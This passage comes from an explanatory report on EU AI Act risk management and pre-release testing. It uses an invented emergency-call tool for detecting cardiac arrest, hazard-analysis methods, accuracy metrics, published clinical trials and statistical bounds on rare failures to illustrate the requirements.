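| Harm | The patient dies or suffers brain damage. If this happens more often to second-language callers, the tool may also interfere with the right to non-discrimination. |

Separating the steps helps because a provider can intervene at more than one of them. It could train the tool on more varied speech or change what the dispatcher does when no alert comes.

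One hazard can lead to several harms. Article 9(9) requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on children and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. People who struggle to explain an emergency in a foreign language are arguably such a group.

Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. A shortage of ambulances also kills cardiac arrest patients, but it falls outside the assessment because the provider cannot reduce it in these ways.

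### Three methods for finding hazards

Once somebody has thought of a hazard, filling in its row in the hazard table is easy. Engineers have developed several systematic methods for finding hazards, and each method misses different ones.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides a system into its parts, or a process into its steps. For each part or step, the team lists the ways it can fail and the causes and effects of each failure. The team usually scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which determines what the team fixes first.

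In the emergency-call tool, the parts might be the audio feed, the speech recognition, the model that looks for signs of cardiac arrest and the alert on the screen. An FMEA would probably find that a poor phone line makes the speech recognition drop words. FMEA is less reliable for ranking failures than for finding them, because it multiplies ordinal ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. A moderate nuisance rated 4, 4 and 4 gets a priority of 64, so it can rank above a deadly failure rated 10, 2 and 2, which gets 40.

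A bigger weakness is that FMEA looks for parts that fail, and in the risk scenario above no part need be broken. The tool may meet its specification, which allows some missed arrests, while the dispatcher behaves as most people would with a tool that is usually right. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that hazards can arise from interactions in the wider system around an AI model, and a part-by-part analysis easily misses such hazards.

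Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The team starts with one unwanted event and asks what could cause it, then what could cause those causes. It joins the causes with "or" gates, where any one is enough, and "and" gates, where all must occur together. If the team knows the probabilities of the basic causes, it can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

For the emergency-call tool, the top event is an arrest that nobody recognises. It requires the tool *and* the dispatcher to miss the arrest. Among second-language callers, the tool misses 100 of the 400 arrests, or 25 per cent, and dispatchers working without the tool miss 48, or 12 per cent. If the two miss arrests independently, the probability that both miss the same one is:

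0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03

The actual number of unrecognised arrests is 60 a year, not 12. When the tool misses an arrest reported by a second-language caller, the dispatcher also misses it 60 per cent of the time, so the probability that both miss it is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15.

The tree's structure is correct in both cases, but the first calculation underestimates the risk by a factor of five. A call that confuses the tool may also confuse the dispatcher, and the absence of an alert from the tool may influence the dispatcher's judgment. Fault trees can represent such dependence, but only if the team already suspects it. Someone must also choose the top event, so a team that doesn't consider discrimination won't draw a tree for it.

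System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the engineer Nancy Leveson, was designed for problems of this kind. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which somebody or something that should have kept the system safe gave the wrong command or gave none. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, contrasts this with the view of accidents as chains of component failures.

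An analysis begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The team then draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls whom and what feedback comes back. In the example, the dispatcher directs the caller, the caller acts on the patient, and the dispatcher gets information from both the caller and the tool. For every control action, the team asks how it could be unsafe. The action "tell the caller to start compressions" could be unsafe in four ways:

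- The dispatcher does not give the instruction although the patient is in cardiac arrest.
- The dispatcher gives it for a patient whose heart is beating.
- The dispatcher gives it too late, after waiting for an alert.
- The dispatcher lets the caller stop too soon, perhaps because the alert has disappeared from the screen.

The team then works out why each unsafe action might happen and turns the answers into safety requirements. For the third case, a requirement might be that dispatchers never have to wait for the tool. For the fourth, it might be that an alert stays visible until somebody dismisses it. An FMEA of the software alone might have missed both requirements.

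STPA is also better suited to harms other than injury. *E-LENS* (2025) notes that STPA's definition of loss is broad enough to include a loss of fairness. A provider could list unequal treatment of callers as a loss and analyse it in the same way as a death.

STPA also has weaknesses. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which compares STPA with FMEA for machine learning, notes that it does not address how likely a risk is, so a provider needs another method for the estimation that Article 9 requires. The basic method also does little to explain how a model came to behave as it does. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) therefore adds data collection and model training to the control structure. In the example, this extension would lead the team to ask who chose the recordings and how many came from second-language callers.

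Sources disagree about how much work STPA takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a researcher applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system and needed only 10 to 12 hours for each analysis. However, those were research exercises, and the researcher had to repeat them for three different scopes because the choice of scope can drastically change the results. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that they found defects whose early correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a modest effort for an emergency service, although the people who ran the pilot were also the ones who judged the incidents preventable.

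The methods work best together. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a paper on an AI aid for operators, describes STPA as a complement to traditional techniques because it captures interactions between technology, people and procedures. For the emergency-call tool, a provider could use FMEA for the software, STPA for the work of the dispatch room and a fault tree to calculate the probability of the worst outcomes. All three depend on what the team can imagine, so they will miss some hazards.

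### Forty risk sources from the text of the Act

A checklist can help a team that has run out of ideas. The Act does not contain one, but *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) derives one from Articles 9 to 15.

They first split the legal text into 111 candidate requirements, then removed permissions, rules addressed to other bodies such as the Commission, and sentences that imposed no duty of their own. Four raters sorted the remaining 87 requirements and found that 27 directly address sources of risk specific to AI, 40 prescribe a process, and 20 prescribe documents.

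All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, are about process, so the article lists no AI-specific sources of risk. Schnitzer and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to leave it to providers to identify risks. The 27 requirements that do address such sources are in the articles on data (11), human oversight (8), accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (6), and information for deployers (2).

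Schnitzer and colleagues compiled a list of 40 risk sources from these requirements and from others that at least one rater had placed in the same category. Seventeen concern data, 13 concern the interaction between people and AI, and 10 are technical or related to cybersecurity. Two fit the emergency-call tool well: "insufficiently representative data", because few of the training calls came from second-language speakers, and "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

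The exact numbers make the classification look more certain than it is. Schnitzer and colleagues measured agreement between the raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.69 overall but only 0.61 for the AI-specific category, on which the list depends. Researchers conventionally call agreement substantial from 0.61 upward. For one pair of raters, a similar measure was only 0.46.

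The raters also worked at the same institution and had similar backgrounds in AI engineering and research. Their agreement shows that people like them can apply the categories consistently, but a lawyer might have read the same articles differently.

The study is also limited because it used the Act as it stood before the 2026 amendment. Three of the 40 sources, all about sensitive personal data, come from Article 10(5). In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), references to a new Article 4a replace references to that provision. The risks remain, but a provider can no longer rely on the list's article numbers.

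Schnitzer and colleagues present the list as a minimum. It does not explicitly cover distribution shift, for example, where the data a system receives in use comes to differ from its training data. This could affect the emergency-call tool if a new phone network altered the sound of calls, or if many people with an unfamiliar accent moved to the area. A provider that considered only the 40 entries would miss this risk, although Article 9 would still require the provider to look for it.

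### Estimating and evaluating the risk

Once the provider has identified a hazard and a scenario, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. For the emergency-call tool, the provider can begin by counting unrecognised cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognise every arrest the tool flags. Of the arrests the tool misses, they recognise 80 per cent when the caller is a native speaker and 40 per cent when the caller is speaking a second language.

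| Per year | Native speakers | Second-language callers | All callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Missed by the tool | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, caught by dispatchers | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Unrecognised with the tool | 60 (1.7%) | 60 (15%) | 120 (3%) |
| Unrecognised without the tool | 272 (7.6%) | 48 (12%) | 320 (8%) |

The tool reduces the total number of unrecognised arrests from 320 to 120, but all of the improvement is among native speakers. Among second-language callers, the number rises from 48 to 60. Without the tool, an arrest reported by a second-language caller is about 1.6 times as likely to go unrecognised as one reported by a native speaker, and the tool raises that ratio to nine.

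If the tool had no effect on how dispatchers work, an arrest would go unrecognised only when the tool missed it and the dispatcher would have missed it without the tool. Among second-language callers, that could happen at most 48 times a year. Since 60 arrests go unrecognised, dispatchers must be missing at least 12 that they would have caught on their own. Difficult calls cannot explain those 12, and the likely cause is automation bias, with dispatchers treating the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no arrest.

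A provider that tested only the software would miss the tool's effect on dispatchers. It would see that the tool detects 90 per cent of arrests or, stated more favourably, that it misses an arrest in only 0.1 per cent of all calls. To discover the effect on dispatchers, the provider has to compare their work with and without the tool, separately for each group of callers.

Failing to recognise a cardiac arrest does not always cause a death. Some patients would die even with immediate compressions, and others survive because a bystander starts compressions without being told. To estimate deaths from the number of unrecognised arrests, the provider therefore needs an estimate, usually from medical research, of how much a delay reduces the chance of survival. The provider should estimate discrimination separately, because the number of deaths does not measure unequal treatment.

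Evaluation means comparing these estimates with the acceptability criteria. The tool would pass a criterion based only on total deaths, but in its present form it would fail one requiring that no group be worse off than before. This is a good reason to set the criteria before anyone knows the results.

### Choosing controls in the right order

If a risk is unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it. The conventional order is to change the design first, then add safeguards, and rely on information and training only for any remaining risk.

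Whether the Act itself requires this order is debatable. Article 9(5) lists the three kinds of measure, which the European Commission slides label safety by design, protective measures and information for safety. The article calls for design changes "in as far as technically feasible" and then for other controls on risks that "cannot be eliminated". This wording makes little sense unless design comes first, but it is less clear that safeguards must come before information and training. VDE says that Article 9 sets no priority among the three and that the order comes from the standard, which seems too narrow a reading. According to VDE, the draft standard's section on the hierarchy of controls puts information and training last.

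The order is practical because a better design works on every call, whoever is on duty, while a safeguard works as long as it triggers at the right moment and people respond to it. A warning in the instructions for use helps only if a tired dispatcher remembers it, and the provider has little control over that.

For the emergency-call tool, the obvious design change is to retrain it on more calls from second-language speakers. Assuming dispatchers still overlook 60 per cent of the arrests the tool misses, the provider can calculate how much the tool must improve. To bring the number of unrecognised arrests in this group back down to 48, the tool can miss at most 80 of the group's 400 arrests. To match the 1.7 per cent rate of unrecognised arrests among native speakers, it can miss only about 11. The first target may be realistic, but the second would require the tool to detect 97 per cent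 of the group's arrests, compared with 75 per cent now.

The provider could also make the tool more sensitive, so that weaker signs trigger an alert. This would create a new risk, because dispatchers who see many false alerts may start to ignore the real ones. The tool processes 396,000 calls a year that do not involve a cardiac arrest, so each additional percentage point in the false alarm rate means 3,960 more false alerts, which is more than the 3,600 arrests it now flags correctly.

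To address the misleading silence, the screen could state that the tool cannot assess the call whenever speech recognition has low confidence in its transcript, and prompt the dispatcher to ask whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. If the tool did not improve, dispatchers would have to catch at least 52 of its 100 misses, instead of 40, to bring unrecognised arrests back down to 48. Poor recognition should trigger this safeguard, not a foreign accent as such, because sorting callers by accent could itself be discriminatory.

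Information and training come last. The instructions for use should state that the tool misses a quarter of arrests reported by second-language callers. Training should teach dispatchers that the lack of an alert is weak evidence against an arrest in such a call. Article 9(5) also requires the provider to consider the knowledge and experience it can expect of the deployer. A small rural control room with no technical staff may need a simpler safeguard than a large city's service.

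### The risk that remains

After choosing its controls, the provider estimates the risk again. Suppose retraining reduces the tool's misses among second-language callers from 100 to 80, and the new prompt raises the share of those misses that dispatchers catch from 40 to 60 per cent. Then 32 arrests in this group would go unrecognised, compared with 48 without the tool. That would still be 8 per cent of the group's arrests, almost five times the rate for native speakers.

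Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge this residual risk both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, because hazards that look tolerable individually may not be tolerable in combination. In the dispatch room, missed arrests, false alerts and extra prompts all compete for the same person's attention. If the overall risk is unacceptable, the provider may not put the tool on the market. If it is acceptable, the provider documents the remaining risks and describes them in the instructions for use, according to VDE.

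The figure of 32 is still unconfirmed. The gains from the two improvements may not add together, because the arrests a better tool still misses could be the ones dispatchers also find hardest to recognise. Until tests with real dispatchers show otherwise, the provider should keep 60 in its risk assessment.

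## How is a high-risk system tested before release?

The provider of the emergency-call tool estimates that 60 cardiac arrests a year go unrecognised among second-language callers. It expects retraining and the new prompt to reduce this to 32, but no test has confirmed this yet. Article 9(8) requires providers to test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose.

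The Act does not explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. The most useful reading is that the threshold must allow for chance in the test results. Under that reading, a provider whose system misses fewer than 12 per cent of one set of calls must still show that the true miss rate is very probably below 12 per cent.

### The test plan

The provider has to fix the thresholds first because a team that has already seen the results can usually find a metric on which its system did well. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management has a chapter on testing, with clauses on the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The numbers are up to the provider. For the call tool, part of the plan might look like this:

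| What the provider measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Share of arrests the tool misses, all callers | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval below 12% |
| The same, second-language callers | Upper end below 20% |
| Share of other calls that trigger a false alert | Upper end below 2.5% |
| Arrests that dispatchers fail to recognise, with and without the tool | No group of callers worse off |
| Response to a breakdown of the tool | Screen shows a warning within five seconds, every time |

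The 20 per cent limit in the second row comes from the risk assessment. Above that limit, second-language callers would be worse off with the tool than without it.

### Choices behind an accuracy figure

A plan like this contains many value judgements. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices behind any accuracy figure: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Its opening example is an app whose makers advertised it as 99.8 per cent accurate at detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well.

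The call tool has the same problem. Only 1 per cent of calls concern a cardiac arrest, so a tool that never raised an alert would be right 99 per cent of the time. If the real tool detected 90 per cent of arrests and raised a false alert in 2 per cent of the other 396,000 calls, it would raise 7,920 false alerts a year.

| Metric | Meaning | Real tool | Tool that never alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all calls it judges correctly | 97.9% | 99% |
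| Recall | Share of arrests it flags | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of its alerts that are right | 31% | No alerts to count |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of other calls without an alert | 94% | 50% |

As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, the Commission's request for standards describes accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. The Act does not mean plain accuracy, a statistic on which a useless tool can score higher than a useful one. Annex IV requires the provider to name its metrics, justify them and report accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall.

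Plain accuracy also gives a missed arrest and a false alert equal weight. A provider can weight them differently, but somebody has to choose the ratio. Suppose a more sensitive setting would catch 100 more arrests a year but raise the false alert rate by one percentage point, or 3,960 calls. This would be an improvement only if a missed arrest is at least 40 times as bad as a false alert. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people reject weighing a death against the efficiency of a health service. But the tool needs some setting, and every setting implies a ratio, even if nobody has written it down.

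Combining metrics can hide the trade-off between false alerts and missed arrests. The popular F1 score merges precision and recall into one number. The call tool, with 31 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall, scores 0.46. A tool with 90 per cent precision and 31 per cent recall would get the same score but miss 2,750 arrests a year instead of 400. Reporting precision and recall separately makes this difference visible, although the provider then needs a threshold for each.

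The threshold can be set by comparing the system with people, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is an average professional or the best one. The threshold also depends on the system's role, and they would set it higher for a program that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups than for one that supplements visits to a general practitioner. The call tool misses 10 per cent of arrests and dispatchers on their own miss 8 per cent, so the tool would fail if it had to beat the dispatchers. It could still help them, because the two do not always miss the same calls.

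### Test data and subgroups

The test calls must be new to the tool. This is hard to ensure because several people may phone about the same collapse. If one of those calls is in the training data and another is in the test data, the tool may do well only because it was trained on the same incident. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the same problem with several photographs of one patient, and suggest dividing the data by patient. The provider of the call tool should divide its recordings by incident. It could also keep all the calls from one control room out of the training data, to test how well the tool works in a new place.

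The next question is how many calls the test needs. If the tool misses a share *p* of *n* independent arrests, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Three months of calls contain about 1,000 arrests. With a measured miss rate of 10 per cent, the true rate probably lies between 8.1 and 11.9 per cent. The tool just passes the first threshold in the plan.

Only 100 of those arrests come from second-language callers. With a miss rate of 25 per cent, the margin of error is 8.5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 16.5 to 33.5 per cent. If the provider retrained the tool and it then missed 20 of another 100 such arrests, the interval would run from about 12 to 28 per cent. That range still includes the old rate of 25, so the test would not show that retraining had helped. To pass the plan's threshold, the tool would have to miss no more than about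 13 of the 100.

Measuring this group's 25 per cent to within 2 points would take about 1,800 arrests, or four and a half years of calls. If the provider also separates male and female callers, each group has about 50 second-language arrests, and the margin widens to 12 points. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that discrimination in such combined groups can go unnoticed because developers often balance their test data for each characteristic but not for combinations of them.

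The provider can test on more second-language arrests by taking every one from its archive or by pooling recordings with other emergency services. It also needs to know which callers were speaking a second language. A caller's first language can indicate ethnic origin, which is a special category of personal data under the GDPR, although first language itself is not. Article 4a, added by the European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, says a provider may process special-category data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

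### Robustness and security

Most recorded calls are ordinary and reveal little about how the tool behaves in a crisis or under attack, so testers have to create those conditions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, a mapping by research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, lists methods for this, including stress tests with extreme loads, deliberate faults in a realistic environment, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses.

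For the call tool, testers could add traffic noise to recordings, replay the call volume of a stormy night and shut off speech recognition mid-call. In the last test, the screen must show that the tool has stopped working, since otherwise the dispatcher could take the missing alert as a sign that the call is harmless. A security tester might try to slip manipulated recordings into the data that will be used to retrain the tool.

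The mapping also includes a calibration check, which tests whether a model's confidence matches its performance. The dispatcher sees the prompt only when the speech recognition software has low confidence in its transcript, so the prompt will not appear if the software is confident in a wrong transcript.

Recordings may also differ from the calls the tool will receive after release. A silent trial, in which the tool runs on live calls but nobody sees its output, can reveal this without affecting anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes such a trial of Google's AI for reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). On 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, the AI detected 54.1 per cent of cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at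 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it influence care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the AI's threshold, a problem the first test alone would have missed.

### From a legal duty to a check

The Luxembourg and Swedish mapping is most useful for showing how an assessor can check the duties in the Act. It sorts the duties into eleven requirements, divides these into smaller ones and adds assessment methods from standards, audit manuals and research. Each method is either a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves.

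For example, one of the smaller requirements in Article 14, on human oversight, is a "human in the loop". The first method for checking it is manual override, in which the assessor confirms that a human operator can take control of the system at any time while it is running. The institutes applied this to software from the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network, checking whether engineers and operators can override the software's decisions.

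The call tool would easily pass this check, because a dispatcher can ignore any alert. But the problem in the risk assessment was that dispatchers trusted the tool when it raised no alert, which left them nothing to override. The mapping's seven methods for human oversight are all controls, not tests, so an assessor could complete them without learning how often people catch the system's mistakes. The institutes do not present their list as exhaustive, and a provider should add a test of human oversight.

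Such a test could use acted calls. Dispatchers would handle some with the tool and some without it, and the testers would plant errors, such as no alert during a cardiac arrest or an alert for somebody who has only fainted. The results would probably be too favourable, because dispatchers who meet four missed arrests in one morning will soon start watching for errors. In real work, each dispatcher in a service of 100 would meet about four a year.

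### Do overseers catch the errors?

Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reports that readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice also misled physicians trained in AI literacy, which weakens the case for providers to rely on training as a safeguard. The studies are few and some have weak designs, and Sánchez concludes that they do not establish how large the effects are or how long they last.

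People also fail to use correct advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent.

Oversight may also weaken with time. One before-and-after study in the review measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies performed without AI. The rate was 28.4 per cent before AI became routine in their work and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain some of that fall. If the effect is real, though, a test before release will overestimate how well people can oversee the system a year later.

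### The Danish trial of alerts for dispatchers

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a tool much like the invented one. The trial ran at Copenhagen's emergency service between September 2018 and December 2019. The model analysed call audio and updated its estimate of the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When it flagged a suspected arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers later used the national cardiac arrest register to confirm which patients had had an arrest.

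| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests in the analysis | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls in which the dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet the model by itself flagged 85.0 per cent of the 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent.

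Part of the explanation is that the trial was designed to detect a larger improvement than the alerts could have produced. Blomberg and colleagues planned for a gain of 10 percentage points, based on the gap between model and dispatchers in an earlier study. But in calls that triggered an alert, dispatchers who did not see it already recognised 90.5 per cent of arrests, so obeying every alert would have added only 9.5 points. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A standard calculation puts the effect somewhere between 2 points worse and 7 points better.

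Dispatchers also had reasons to ignore the alerts. Of the 2,581 alerts in the group where dispatchers were meant to see them, 2,122 were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that the tool did not explain its predictions. It is unclear from the trial which reason mattered more. The tool was also out of service so often that it processed only three quarters of the calls, a problem that no test on recordings would have revealed.

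Little research has followed the trial. *Cardiac Arrest* (2025), a review of technology in this field, concluded from the trial that such tools need fewer false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2026), a systematic review, found only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

The trial gives reason to doubt an untested assumption in the invented tool's risk assessment, that dispatchers recognise every arrest the tool flags. In Copenhagen they missed 22 of 318, or about 7 per cent. If dispatchers missed the same share of the invented tool's 3,600 correct alerts, another 249 arrests a year would go unrecognised. The total would rise from 120 to 369, which is more than the 320 that go unrecognised without any tool.

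### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can improve results in practice comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

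The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI does not make interval cancers much more common. The protocol allowed an increase of at most 20 per cent, or a ratio of 1.20, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just below that. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

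This is a probabilistic threshold of the kind Article 9(8) seems to require. The result depends heavily on the margin chosen, since the same data would have failed with a margin of 15 per cent. The provider of the call tool also needs a margin, because no finite test can rule out a slight disadvantage for second-language callers.

In the trial, screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly received a negative result. According to Sánchez, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

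One likely reason AI helped here and not in Copenhagen is that the Swedish programme reorganised the work around the AI, which decided how many radiologists looked at each image, while the Danish tool only added a message to a busy dispatcher's screen. Radiologists can also take a second look, but a dispatcher has to act within a minute or two.

The Swedish trial took almost five years to produce a result, and software changes faster than that. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which the trial used, with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. The new version is probably at least as good, but nobody has tested it in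 a trial like the Swedish one. A provider that relies on published trials should check which version each trial used.

### Testing in real conditions under the Act

Article 60 lets providers test a high-risk system on real cases before release. It applies outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing environments that member states must have running by 2 August 2027. A test that meets the conditions does not count as putting the system into service. The main conditions are:

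- The market surveillance authority approves a testing plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the provider may generally go ahead.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, which the provider can extend by another six.
- The people who take part give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. There is an exception for law enforcement.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
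- People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output.

Originally, Article 60 covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council extended it in 2026 to products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, although other laws on testing those products still apply. For products under Section B, which include cars, aircraft and now machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state allow such tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework that requires a testing plan, and must notify the Commission.

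Article 60a keeps most of the conditions in Article 60 but omits the last one listed above. The reason is probably practical, since nobody can reverse an emergency stop on a motorway. But the omission loosens the rules where a mistake during a test could injure a passer-by, and national frameworks will have to compensate with other safeguards.

Consent is the first obstacle to testing the call tool. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers gave written consent but the callers did not. The Act requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, defined as the people who participate in it. If that means only the dispatchers, the provider can follow the Danish example. If it also includes callers, a trial is practically impossible, because nobody can give informed consent while a relative lies unconscious.

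The second obstacle is that Article 60 limits testing to 12 months. The Danish trial ran for 16 months, and the Swedish one recruited women for 20. A year of calls would be enough to detect a fall in unrecognised arrests from 8 to 3 per cent among all callers, but not the rise from 12 to 15 per cent among second-language callers, who would contribute only about 200 arrests to each half of the trial. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, the provider would need about 2,000 arrests in each half, which would take ten years of calls.

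## How much testing would show that a dangerous failure is rare?

The call tool misses one arrest in ten, so a few months of calls are enough to measure that rate. Other failures are much rarer. Suppose the tool's software sits on the phone line, and some crashes would cut the caller off. The provider wants to show that this happens in fewer than one call in a million. Testing will probably produce no such crash, so the provider has to work out how much a test without crashes proves.

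### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability of losing any one call. If the calls are independent, the probability that *n* calls in a row get through is (1 − p)^n. The provider looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

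p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after *n* trials without a failure. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the provider needs 3 million calls without a loss, or 7.5 years of the service's traffic. EU rules on automated vehicles give one death per 10 million driving hours as a guide level. Showing that automated cars stay below that level takes about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night.

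The 95 per cent figure means that a tool that loses exactly one call in a million would pass this test only 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the tool is good enough. A tool that is good enough can still fail. A tool that loses one call in 2 million, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3 million calls without a loss. Even a tool that loses one call in 10 million would fail about one time in four.

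If the tool loses one call during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The bound is now the failure rate p at which *at most one* failure in n calls has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, and solving e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 4.74. The test then needs 4.7 million calls, which take almost 12 years. The provider also has to plan for the longer test from the start. If it extends the test only because a call was lost, a tool that loses one call in a million gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

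### What the rule assumes

Besides independence, the rule assumes that the trials come from real use, that the system stays the same and that somebody notices every failure. All of these assumptions are hard to meet with AI systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, noted that a program's reliability depends on where people use it. Three million calls from one city are weak evidence of how a program will perform in a region with a different dialect and an older phone network. Similarly, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) warns that evidence from an automated car's autumn and winter driving may not represent its spring and summer driving.

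A dropped call is easy to notice, but a missed cardiac arrest looks like any other call until somebody checks what happened to the patient. If the service detects only half of its failures, 3 million calls without a recorded failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 500,000, not one in a million.

Records can also lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that monitors an automated car and intervenes when it detects danger. They found that logs which count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. It can also be unclear whether the monitor failed at all. If it brakes and no crash follows, the assessor has to reconstruct whether the car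 would have crashed without braking.

AI systems violate the assumption that the system stays the same more often than they violate any other. If the provider retrains the call tool every three months, each version handles about 100,000 calls, and a version with no dangerous failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only one in 33,000. The intention to improve the system with each update does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without failure.

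If the provider can show that retraining leaves the code that handles the phone line unchanged, the old evidence about lost calls still counts. The provider can't make this argument for missed arrests, because retraining changes the model that detects arrests.

### Aircraft and cars

Littlewood and Strigini wrote mainly about software in roles such as flight control. A requirement often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that just meets this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

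They used a Bayesian calculation that starts from a kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *t* hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals t₀, this probability is one half. To have a 50% chance that the system will run for a billion hours without failure, an observer must therefore first see it run for a billion hours without failure, which takes about 114,000 years.

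Fixing faults found during testing gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that rarely cause failures remain. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold.

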